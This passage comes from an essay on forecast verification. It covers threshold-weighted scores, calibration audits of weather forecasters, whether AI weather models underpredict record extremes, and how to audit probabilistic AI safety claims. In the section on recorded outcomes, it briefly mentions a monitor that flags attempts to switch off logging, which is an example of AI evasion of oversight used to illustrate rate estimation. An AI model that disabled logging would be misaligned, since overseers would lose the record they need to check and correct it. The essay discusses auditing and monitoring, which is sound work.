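where w(z) might be 1 above 50 millimetres and 0 below. This is still a sum of proper Brier scores, with weights that nobody can influence, so it is proper. The verifier computes it for every day, including the quiet ones. In the earlier example with runs of 10, 20 and 60 millimetres, the score above 50 millimetres is 10 × (1/3)², or 1.1, even though only 30 millimetres fell. The ensemble pays for having predicted an extreme that didn't come. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score put the best forecast ahead of the extremist again, by 0.018 to 0.575.

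Taggart extended the idea to forecasts of a single number. With a threshold of 20 millimetres, the score equals the squared error if the forecast and the observation are both above the threshold, and is zero if both are below. The penalty is 100 if the forecast is 15 and the observation is 30, and 200 if the forecast is 30 and the observation is 15. The ordinary squared error is 225 in both cases. Taggart shows that this score averages the avoidable losses of users who act at thresholds above 20 millimetres, which connects it to the cost-loss rule.

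These scores have changed some practical conclusions. Loveday and Hertneky cite an earlier study by Loveday and others in which the ordinary squared error showed no significant difference between meteorologists' temperature forecasts and automated ones. The threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists' forecasts were better at extremes.

Loveday and Hertneky used 32 months of rain gauge data to compare GraphCast with HRRR, a physics-based weather model for the United States with a 3-kilometre grid. They treated the grid points around each gauge as an ensemble, so that a forecast would not be penalised twice for putting a storm in slightly the wrong place. When the two models' ensembles covered areas of similar size, HRRR had the better CRPS at all lead times up to two days. For rain above the local 99th percentile, HRRR was better only at short lead times.

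### Do weighted scores detect more?

Threshold-weighted scores are proper, but Lerch and colleagues doubted that they were much better than ordinary scores at identifying the better forecast. Neyman and Pearson proved that if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities the two forecasts gave to all the data. The ordinary logarithmic score makes almost exactly this comparison, so ignoring data below a threshold can only lose information.

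They also found a more serious problem in small samples. In simulations of 100 observations, they compared two imperfect forecasts that differed only in the upper half of the range. Raising the threshold made the better forecast easier to identify when the true distribution had a thin upper tail, but when the tail was heavy, it made the worse forecast increasingly likely to score better. If no observation exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above it, and the one who put less there scores better. For example, if the true chance of an extreme is 1% a day, there is a 37% chance that 100 days will contain none. A forecaster who said 0.1% every day would then score better than one who correctly said 1%.

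Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, replied that a user who cares only about heavy rain doesn't need to know which forecast is better overall. They simulated two forecasts that were equally wrong, one about low values and the other about high values. Ordinary scores couldn't distinguish them, but weighted scores correctly rated the one that was right about high values as better. Holzmann and Klar also found this pattern in daily returns on Deutsche Bank shares, where two models were about equally good overall but one was better for losses and the other for gains. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) reports similar simulations with several variables at once.

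For this purpose, Holzmann and Klar recommend a version of the logarithmic score called the censored likelihood score. If the observed amount is above the threshold, the score uses the probability density that the forecaster gave to that exact amount. Otherwise, it uses only the total probability that the forecaster gave to staying below the threshold.

I find no real contradiction between the two papers.

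Holzmann and Klar show that weighted scores measure something different from ordinary scores, but weighting doesn't remove the small-sample problem. A verifier with few extremes should report both scores and the number of observations that exceeded the threshold.

### What no score can detect

Proper scores cannot assess some properties of the tail, even with unlimited data. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that under any proper score, a forecast can be badly wrong about the far tail and still have an expected score as close as you like to the best possible.

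The proof mixes the true distribution with a tiny share of a distribution that has a much heavier tail. However small the share, the heavier tail eventually dominates, so the mixture gives far too much probability to the most extreme values. But with a share of one in a million, the mixture's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most one in a million at any threshold. The expected Brier score at that threshold is then worse by at most one trillionth.

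They also proved that no score rewards an honest answer to a question like "What is the largest possible amount of rain?" The honest answer jumps as soon as the forecaster gives even a tiny probability to a larger amount, while expected scores change smoothly.

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, offer a partial workaround. They divide the largest observations by a high threshold, which rises as the sample grows, and score forecasts of these ratios. The scores can show how quickly the tail thins out, but the method needs many large observations and assumes the tail follows a power law. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes a separate check of calibration for extreme outcomes.

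Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often need something less extreme, such as a high quantile, which is easier to score. An AI company could apply this by asking "What level of damage will 1 in 1,000 deployments exceed?" instead of "What is the worst this model could do?" Forecasters could be scored on their answers to this new question, although scoring them well would take many thousands of deployments.

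### Judging AI evaluators by selected cases

The forecaster's dilemma also applies to people who assess AI systems. Suppose three evaluators assess the same 200 deployments, 4 of which lead to a serious incident. The alarmist always gives a 90% chance of a serious incident, and the reassurer always gives 0.1%. The careful evaluator gives 20% for 15 deployments, 3 of which lead to a serious incident, and 0.5% for the other 185.

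| | Brier, incidents only | Brier, uneventful only | Brier, all | Logarithmic, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.794 | 2.26 |
| Reassurer | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| Careful evaluator | 0.73 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.07 |

An inquiry that looks only at incidents would favour the alarmist, while a company that points to its uneventful releases would favour the reassurer. The careful evaluator scores best only when all the deployments are counted, and the lead over the reassurer is much clearer under the logarithmic score. If there had been no incidents yet, the reassurer would be ahead on every score, so a short record without incidents is weak evidence of good judgement.

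A verdict of "low risk" can't be entered in this table because it doesn't give a probability. After an incident, the logarithmic penalty would be 6.9 if "low" meant 0.1% and 3.0 if it meant 5%, so anyone who assigns the probability afterwards determines the score.

Even when forecasters state probabilities and are graded with a proper score, a prize for first place can encourage dishonesty, because honest forecasts give the best expected score but not necessarily the best chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a hidden fair coin decides whether a whole series of flips comes up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The honest forecast for each flip is 50%. But if one person always says 67% and another always says 33%, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecast in a long series, having guessed the hidden coin. Forecasts about AI could be linked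 in the same way if many of them depend on one uncertainty, such as whether a common safety technique keeps working. Paying evaluators according to their score, rather than their rank, would remove this incentive.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Proper scores reward honest probabilities for what the verifier records. If the records contain errors, the forecast with the best expected score is no longer the probability of the event itself. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% in a set of questions whose answers came from an AI search tool.

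Suppose 1% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round. An event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 then has about a 1.1% chance of being recorded as having happened, and an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 has about a 1.0% chance. A forecaster who wants a good score should forecast about 1% for both, so the records are of little use for telling the two events apart.

Wrongly recorded events distort the logarithmic score most. Suppose that no events occurred in 1,000 cases, but 10 were recorded by mistake. A forecaster who said 1 in 1,000,000 each time gets a total penalty of 138, while one who said 1 in 1,000 gets about 70. One who said 1 in 100 gets only 56, even though that forecast was the furthest from the truth.

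Paleka and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond rare events. In their example, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share η of outcomes is recorded wrongly. A forecaster can score better than with honest probabilities by never forecasting below 2η ÷ (1 + 2η) or above 1 minus that figure. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the limits are about 9% and 91%. The average score improves only slightly here, from 0.550 to 0.545, because few of the probabilities are extreme.

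Errors in records of AI misconduct are unlikely to be symmetric. If half of all incidents go unnoticed, a forecaster scores best by stating half the true probability. False alarms reward overstatement. In a million sessions, the monitor described earlier flagged 90 of 100 real attempts to switch off logging and 1% of the other sessions. It would therefore record attempts in about 1% of sessions, when the true rate was 0.01%. If people then reviewed all 10,089 flagged sessions and removed the false alarms, the recorded rate would be 0.009%, which is close enough to the true rate for scoring most forecasts.

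## Calibration and how it is audited

Users can take a forecast of 20% at face value if the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that the event happens on 20% of the occasions when they forecast 20%, and likewise for every other probability they use. A forecaster's average score doesn't show whether they are calibrated.

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather. In the earlier example of a station with gales on 10 of 100 winter days, someone who said 10% every day would be perfectly calibrated. But those forecasts would be useless to a ferry company that wants to know which days to stay in port, because they have no discrimination, meaning they don't separate the days with gales from the days without. The skilled forecaster in that example, who said 40% on 20 days and 2.5% on the other 80, was just as well calibrated and also discriminated between them.

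Forecasts are sharp if they are close to 0% or 100%. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can achieve it by exaggerating. If the skilled forecaster said 100% instead of 40%, and 0% instead of 2.5%, the forecasts would be as sharp as possible. They would discriminate as well as before, because the same 20 days would get the higher forecast, but they would be badly calibrated.

### Reliability diagrams

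To draw a reliability diagram, a verifier groups the forecasts by stated probability and works out how often the event happened in each group. Each group becomes a point, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. Forecasts whose points lie on the diagonal are calibrated. The forecaster overstated the probability where points fall below the diagonal and understated it where they fall above.

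The table below has the figures for two such diagrams. They come from *What's the chance of rain?*, a guide to The Weather Channel, a large US broadcaster and website. The forecasts cover the south-eastern United States from April to September in 2009 and 2010.

| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained, one day ahead | How often it rained, nine days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 22% |
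| 20% | 12% | 26% |
| 30% | 26% | 28% |
| 40% | 47% | 31% |
| 50% | 57% | 30% |
| 60% | 67% | 36% |
| 70% | 86% | too few forecasts |
| 80% | 83% | too few forecasts |
| 90% | 84% | too few forecasts |
| 100% | 91% | too few forecasts |

In the reliability diagram for forecasts made one day ahead, the points rise steeply, so the forecasts discriminated well. The points lie below the diagonal from 10% to 30% and above it from 40% to 80%. For forecasts made nine days ahead, the points are almost flat. It rained after 17% of the forecasts of 0% and only 36% of the forecasts of 60%, so a calibrated forecaster with the same information would have kept every forecast between 17% and 36%.

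### Splitting a score into its parts

A verifier can also work out how much of a score comes from poor calibration. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, give the general formula:

mean score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

For the Brier score, uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and the forecaster can't change it. Discrimination is the average squared difference between each forecast group's observed frequency and the base rate. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Here are the results for the gale forecasts, with one more forecaster who says 60% when the right figure is 40%.

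| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every day | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 40% or 2.5% | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0675 |
| 60% or 2.5% | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.008 | 0.0755 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.0725 | 0.14 |

The forecaster who says 60% when the event happens 40% of the time is miscalibrated, but still beats the perfectly calibrated baseline that says 10% every day. Paleka and colleagues warn that judging language models by their calibration can penalise useful forecasts. Miscalibration is also easier to fix than a failure to distinguish high-risk days from low-risk ones. A user who knows the forecaster's record can read 60% as 40%, but adjusting the baseline's 10% would still give the same forecast every day.

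Biegert and colleagues use relabelling to extend the split to other scores. They replace each forecast with a corrected version that fits the outcomes as well as possible without reversing the order of the forecasts. Miscalibration is the amount by which the correction improves the score, and discrimination is the amount by which the corrected forecasts beat a constant forecast of the average outcome. In a small sample, some of the apparent miscalibration will be noise, because the correction also fits random variation in the data.

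### An audit of The Weather Channel

In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) audited the company's forecasts from outside. The company didn't archive them, so Bickel and Kim copied them from its website daily from November 2004 to January 2006. They began with one city in each state and dropped eight where the nearest suitable weather station was too far away or its elevation differed too much, leaving 42 places and 169,163 forecasts, from the same day to nine days ahead. They checked these against hourly rainfall records from a government archive, counting 0.01 inches or more between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. as rain.

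For the same day, The Weather Channel said 20% on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on only 5.5% of them. To see whether chance could explain a gap like this, Bickel and Kim calculated a 99% band around each stated probability f:

f ± 2.576 × √(f(1 − f) ÷ N),

where N is the number of forecasts. For these forecasts the band runs from 18.5% to 21.5%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Anyone who ignored the forecast and assumed the base rate of 18% would have been slightly closer to the truth.

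The company's same-day rain forecasts were well calibrated from 40% to 90%, but not at 30% or below, or at 100%. On average, they gave a 23.2% chance of rain, and it rained 18.0% of the time. They still had a skill of 36% relative to the base rate, but forecasts made eight and nine days ahead had negative skill.

The journalist Nate Silver suggested a commercial motive for forecasting too much rain, in an article excerpted in Curry's *The weatherman is not a moron* (2012). People don't mind an unexpectedly sunny day, but they blame the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that if the rain forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". In a passage from his book that appears on the economics website Econlib, Silver calls the bias deliberate.

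Bickel and Kim, who had also consulted Rose, offered a more mundane explanation. The company's meteorologists changed the probabilities indirectly, by editing the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then adjusted the numbers to match. It counted any probability up to 29% as a dry forecast and seemed to treat all of these as nearly equivalent. Both explanations could be true, since a company that benefits from forecasting too much rain has little reason to fix software that does so. The calibration figures alone aren't enough to establish the cause.

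### The National Weather Service did better, but not on calibration

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the exercise with 12.8 million probability of precipitation (PoP) forecasts for 734 stations over two years. They included the National Weather Service (NWS), the US government forecaster, which erred in the opposite direction. Its forecasts for three days ahead in the warm half of the year averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of this gap may arise because they counted every blank on the NWS website as 0%, when the site usually left 10% forecasts blank too.

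Most of the NWS's stated probabilities fell outside the 99% band, but its one-day forecasts were still more skilful than The Weather Channel's. The NWS had a skill score of 0.469 in the cool half of the year and 0.358 in the warm half, compared with 0.420 and 0.330 for The Weather Channel. When the NWS's skill score is split into its components, the discrimination term is roughly ten times as large as the miscalibration term.

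With so many forecasts, the band is also very narrow. If the NWS said 40% on 20,000 occasions, rain on 41% of them would count as miscalibrated, though few users would care. The band assumes the forecasts are independent, but one storm can bring rain to dozens of stations. Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for this would widen the band. An auditor should therefore report the size of the error as well as whether the forecasts passed the test.

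The Weather Channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Bickel and colleagues report that the company did this deliberately because it thought users would take 50% as an admission of ignorance. A 50% forecast actually meant that rain was much more likely than usual, since the base rate was less than half that.

### Checking the tail separately

A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about extremes, because they are a tiny share of cases. As the previous section explained, proper scores can miss serious errors in the far tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* proves that the most common check of overall calibration can miss them too. It proposes checking forecasts of both how often extremes occur and how large they are when they do.

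The check on frequency is called the occurrence ratio:

occurrence ratio = number of observed exceedances ÷ sum of the forecast probabilities of exceedance.

Suppose a forecaster's daily probabilities of more than 50 millimetres of rain add up to 20 over several years, but 30 days exceed that amount. The ratio of observed to expected days is 1.5, so the forecaster understated the risk. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found a ratio of 1.48 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and about 0.97 for Google's WeatherNext 2.

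The check on size uses only the days above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 millimetres of rain, the forecast gave a 10% chance of exceeding it and a 4% chance of more than 70 millimetres, and 70 millimetres fell. The forecast put 6 of those 10 percentage points on amounts between 50 and 70 millimetres, so the observation gets a value of 0.6. Over many days, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are close to 1, the extremes were larger than the forecaster expected.

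Neither check is enough by itself. A forecaster who halves every probability above 50 millimetres will pass the check on size, because halving doesn't change the relative chances of 60 and 90 millimetres, but will have an occurrence ratio of 2. Another forecaster might predict the right number of extremes overall, and so have an occurrence ratio of 1, but give the high probabilities on the wrong days. When an extreme came, it would usually be much larger than they had allowed for.

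### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose a company says that its model will misbehave in 1 in 1,000 cases, and a critic thinks the rate is 1 in 200. In 1,900 independent cases, the company expects 1.9 incidents and the critic expects 9.5. An auditor could decide in advance to side with the critic if five or more incidents occur. If the company is right, there is a 4.4% chance of five or more, and if the critic is right, there is a 4.0% chance of four or fewer. About 1,900 cases are therefore enough to keep both kinds of mistake below 5%.

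With fewer cases, the result is often unclear. After 598 cases without an incident, the auditor could reject the critic's figure at the usual 5% level. But even if the company's figure is right, there is a 45% chance of at least one incident in 598 cases.

The number of cases needed to tell two probabilities apart grows in proportion to the rarity of the event. Telling 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 20,000 takes about 190,000 cases. The number also grows quickly as the two probabilities get closer. Telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 500 takes about 15,700. These counts assume independent cases, and running nearly the same prompt 1,900 times might provide little more information than running it a few times.

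### What pooling hides

Auditors usually get enough cases by pooling places or types of event. Bickel and Kim had 4,930 same-day forecasts of 20%, or about 117 per city. With only one city's forecasts, the 99% band would run from about 10% to 30%, so they could have missed an error of several percentage points. The occurrence ratio also lets an auditor pool forecasts with different probabilities. If a company makes 400 independent claims whose stated chances of being wrong add up to 2, and 9 turn out to be wrong, it was almost certainly overconfident. If the stated chances had been right, the probability of 9 or more errors would have been about 1 in 4,000.

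Errors in opposite directions can cancel out when forecasts are pooled. When The Weather Channel forecast a 30% chance of rain, it rained 34% of the time in California and Nevada, according to *TWC West*, and 25% of the time in four Midwestern states, according to *TWC East North Central*. An equal mix of the two would give 29.5%, which looks almost perfect. Pooling can also hide where an error is concentrated. In the 2008 audit, same-day forecasts were too high by an average of 5.2 percentage points over the whole year, but by 2.9 points in the cool half and 8.6 in the warm half.

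Repeating the calibration check within groups chosen in advance can reveal errors that cancel out overall. Bickel and colleagues did this for nine regions, two seasons and three lead times, and The Weather Channel had more skill than the NWS in only 3 of the 54 combinations. An auditor of AI claims could check biology and cybersecurity separately, since a company that overstates one risk and understates the other might look calibrated overall. But each group must then have enough cases of its own.

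### Auditing AI safety claims

An audit like Bickel and Kim's would need an archive of stated probabilities, and AI companies rarely state any. Weather forecasters have also been reluctant to state them. In April 1997 the NWS predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold 52. Its past errors implied about a 35% chance of water going over the levees, according to the article that Curry excerpted. The NWS emphasised only the 49-foot prediction, because its forecasters feared that the public would lose confidence if they admitted uncertainty. The river reached 54 feet. Nobody can measure the calibration of a forecast that gives no probability, and the same is true of a claim that severe misalignment is "very unlikely". The archive would also have to include every claim, because otherwise a company could make itself look calibrated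 by withdrawing the ones that failed.

The auditor would then need outcomes to compare with the forecasts. Bickel and Kim could check rain forecasts against a public archive that neither they nor The Weather Channel controlled. For AI, someone would have to decide in advance what counts as an incident, or which later test would show that a model had a capability.

Finding enough comparable cases would be harder still. Suppose a company made 80 safety claims a year, eight about each of ten models, and gave each claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. It would take about 24 years to tell whether the true chance was 1 in 200, and claims about similar models are not independent anyway. Claims about rates of behaviour in everyday use are much easier to audit, because a popular model can quickly provide 190,000 sessions.

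The auditor should also have no stake in the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives an example of what can go wrong. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

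Sarma and colleagues also explain why forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are hard to audit. They define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It is a one-time event that, in their view, has not happened yet, so there are no resolved forecasts of it to check. Forecasters do have records on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain benchmark score by the end of the year. But forecasters who are well calibrated on these may be poorly calibrated on vaguer questions about the distant future. AI researchers and skilled general forecasters also have different kinds of expertise, and there is no empirical basis for deciding whose forecasts of AGI deserve more weight.

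The Weather Channel's record suggests that the worry about long-range questions is reasonable. When it forecast a 60% chance of rain in the south-eastern states, it rained 67% of the time for forecasts made one day ahead but only 36% of the time for those made nine days ahead. Bickel and Kim point out that calibration doesn't have to get worse at longer range, because forecasters who know less can stay closer to the base rate. The Weather Channel's calibration got worse for forecasts more than six days ahead, which its meteorologists rarely edited after the computer produced them. A good record on short-range questions is therefore weak evidence about long-range forecasts that come from a different method.

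## Do AI weather models miss record-breaking extremes?

Good forecasts of ordinary weather are also weak evidence that a model can forecast weather that has never happened before. This is a particular worry with AI weather models, because they have no local examples of record-breaking weather to learn from. A physics-based model uses the same equations whether or not the weather breaks a record. In 2026 several research groups tested whether AI models miss record-breaking extremes, and they reached opposite conclusions, largely because they scored the forecasts differently.

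### The April result

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES, ECMWF's single physics-based forecast, with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, three AI models that also give a single forecast. It counts a temperature as a heat record if it was higher than every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and defines cold and wind records the same way. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020. The number of independent events was far smaller, since one heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring grid cells.

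Over all days in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. But for record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every lead time, and the gap was largest in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. They thought AI ensembles would probably have similar problems because they are trained on the same data.

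Dumé (2026) reported the result in *Physics World* under the headline "Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events", which doesn't mention records. The omission matters because most extreme weather has precedents. A review by Messori and colleagues found that AI models are generally competitive on extremes within the range of past data, and mostly better for temperature.

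### Two checks for false alarms

An error averaged only over observed records leaves out false alarms, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this, advised against using such an error as the only criterion, and ran two checks.

In one of them, they selected cases by forecast instead of by observation, keeping only those in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still had lower errors, though on a much smaller sample. But requiring both models to forecast a record removes every false alarm that HRES raised alone. If HRES forecasts records much more often than GraphCast does, this check leaves out most of HRES's false alarms.

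In the other check, Zhang and colleagues shifted each model's forecasts up or down in steps. At each step, they recorded the share of records the model caught and the share of its record forecasts that came true. HRES had fewer false alarms than GraphCast when both caught the same share of records. This is better evidence than the errors on observed records, because shifting the forecasts can compensate for a model's tendency to forecast too few records.

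Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of checking the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, which comes from the same system as HRES. Using different references complicates the comparison. The team also checked HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same operational analysis, and HRES again had smaller errors on record-breaking events.

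### What a single forecast aims at

Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 30 °C or 40 °C, with equal probability, depending on whether a cold front arrives. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35 °C. Its squared error is 25 either way, while a forecast of 30 °C or 40 °C has an error of 0 or 100, which averages 50. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, even if that average is very unlikely to occur. HRES, by contrast, runs the equations once and gives one possible outcome.

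This difference alone could produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose July temperatures at a station follow a bell curve with an average of 25 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. A physics-based run has the same average and spread, and its correlation with the observed temperature is 0.8. A second model has the same information, but training it to minimise squared error makes it move every forecast a fifth of the way back towards 25 °C. When the physics-based run gives 35 °C, the second model gives 33 °C. The two would perform as follows.

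| | Physics-based run | Model trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error over all days | 2.5 °C | 2.4 °C |
| Average forecast on days that reach 37 °C | 34.6 °C | 32.7 °C |
| Average forecast on days that reach 41 °C | 37.8 °C | 35.2 °C |
| Typical error on days that reach 41 °C | 4.0 °C | 6.1 °C |

The trained model is slightly better over all days and much worse on the hottest ones. It underestimates the days of 37 °C by 4.3 °C and the days of 41 °C by 5.8 °C, so its error grows with the margin of the record. This example doesn't depend on whether the model has seen such temperatures before. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that even an ideal forecast of the average can underestimate extremes by more as researchers select more extreme cases. The growing errors are therefore not evidence of a cap, though they don't rule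 one out.

A comparison between two physics-based forecasts supports this explanation. Wessel and colleagues found that for more than 80% of heat records in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. HRES also had much smaller errors on those records. The ENS average has the same weakness on records as the AI models, and a lack of physics can't be the cause because ENS is physics-based.

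The April paper's practical warning still holds. People who prepare only for the temperature in a single AI forecast will tend to underprepare on the worst days.

### One set of forecasts, several scores

In October 2026, Biegert, Zhang and two colleagues scored the same forecasts in several ways. They compared HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on record heat, cold and wind over land in 2022. They started all four models from the same analysis and also checked the forecasts against it.

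When they averaged the squared error over observed records only, HRES generally did best at all lead times, as in April. They then used Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms. On this score, Aurora generally did best, and HRES did worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

The heat-record results in the table show why. The last two columns give the share of each model's threshold-weighted error that came from misses and from false alarms. The rest came from records that the model correctly forecast but whose size it got wrong.

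| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false | Forecasts per observed record | Error from misses | Error from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 7% | 86% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 28% | 59% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 60% | 31% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 58% | 19% |

For every 100 observed heat records, HRES correctly forecast 53 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora correctly forecast 27 and raised 11. A score calculated only from observed records leaves out the 99 false alarms, which were the main source of HRES's error on the other score.

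Which model is more useful depends on the user's cost-loss ratio. For every 100 records that occurred, HRES issued 114 more record forecasts than Aurora, and 26 of those extra forecasts were hits. The extra forecasts are therefore worth having only if protection costs less than about 23% of the loss it prevents.

The threshold-weighted squared error penalises a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. Suppose the record is 40 °C. If a model forecasts 38 °C and the temperature reaches 42 °C, the penalty is 4. If it forecasts 42 °C and the temperature reaches only 38 °C, the penalty is 12, three times as large, although most people would say that missing a record heatwave is worse. Biegert and colleagues point this out and warn against reading the factor of three as an economic cost. They add that the score still rewards forecasts of the average, so it arguably favours models trained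 on squared error.

They also split the threshold-weighted error into discrimination and miscalibration. Discrimination was similar for all the models, though somewhat worse for Pangu-Weather, so most of the differences in error came from miscalibration. The single forecasts contained roughly the same information about where and when records would fall, and differed mainly in how readily they predicted values above the old record. A user who knows a model's past errors can partly correct for this.

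Even the result on observed records depended on the area evaluated. When Biegert and colleagues added the oceans and Antarctica, Aurora had smaller errors than HRES on heat records at every lead time. Over land, HRES forecast 1.52 heat records for each one observed, but over the whole globe it forecast only 0.36.

### Comparing the information in the forecasts

If models differ mainly in calibration, researchers can recalibrate them all in the same way before comparing them. Biegert, Allen and colleagues did this in June 2026 in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. For each model and place, they replaced each single forecast with a probability distribution based on what had followed similar forecasts, keeping the forecasts in the same order from lowest to highest. If temperatures of 41 °C often followed a model's forecasts of 38 °C, the new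 forecast would include a chance of 41 °C.

They then scored the distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS. On monthly records in 2020, GraphCast scored better than HRES for every lead time, type of record and variable they considered (temperature, wind speed, air pressure and rainfall).

This approach measures how good the forecasts could be after correction, rather than how good they are as issued. It also fits the correction to the same year it scores, which a real forecaster can't do. Biegert and colleagues tested how much this mattered by fitting corrections for Pangu-Weather and HRES to 2018 and 2019 and applying them to 2020. The ranking mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds. Forecasters have few past cases from which to learn a correction for record-breaking events.

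GraphCast's advantage was also less complete in the October comparison, where HRES did best on this score at short lead times. The June comparison used ERA5 as the reference, while the October comparison used the operational analysis and the operational versions of the AI models.

### Ensembles avoid the problem of averages

Suppose a town's heat record is 40 °C, and an ensemble's forecasts for tomorrow follow a bell curve with an average of 39 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. A single forecast of 39 °C gives no sign of a record, but the ensemble shows a 16% chance of one. Comparing AI ensembles with physics-based ensembles is also fairer than comparing an average with a single run, because both ensembles estimate a probability distribution.

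Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from ENS, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast. For forecasts of records three days ahead, the Brier score of WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than that of ENS, and GenCast's was 21% better. They also corrected the average and spread of ENS using its errors from 2018 and 2019, as many weather services do in some form. This improved the ENS score by 14%, which closed only part of the gap.

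Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were higher than every ENS member had forecast, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. When London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any of the 50 ENS members had forecast 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, had given substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

These percentages cover only cases in which a record was broken, so they favour ensembles that predict too much heat. The corrected version of ENS missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2, at 9–16%, but its probabilities implied about 40% more records than occurred. The Brier scores are safer evidence because they cover all days.

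Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against ENS for 2022: WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast, and two research models called ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. They used ERA5 as the main reference and scored the part of each forecast beyond the historical record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles were 18–34% better than ENS for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, these advantages shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three were 16–19% better than ENS, but the small version of GenCast was 29% worse.

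They also found that, for heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record fell, because it gave less probability to records that didn't happen. When a record did fall, its overall CRPS was 3% worse than ENS's. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting skill, but someone who hears that an AI model is "better at records" would probably expect better forecasts of the records that happen. The other three AI ensembles improved both when a record fell and when none did.

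The AI ensembles' advantage over ENS in heat forecasts also grew as Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold further above the old record. They raised it in steps scaled to the usual year-to-year variation in each location's monthly maximum. At two standard deviations above the record, the AI ensembles were 55–62% better than ENS two days ahead. The advantage should have shrunk if the AI ensembles' forecasts had a cap near the old record that physics-based models lacked.

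This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test year contained only 28 such cases, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. ENS also gave these extreme temperatures about 8 times as much total probability as their frequency justified. Part of the growing advantage therefore came from errors in ENS. According to the paper, those errors might partly reflect differences between the climates of ECMWF's model and ERA5.

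### Deciding which records fell

ERA5 and the operational analysis are both reconstructions of the weather, and they differ on extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 using ERA5 and 795,818 using the operational analysis. Only 317,268 cases were in both, about half of the ERA5 records and 40% of the operational analysis records, although many of the unmatched cases were close to each other in place and time.

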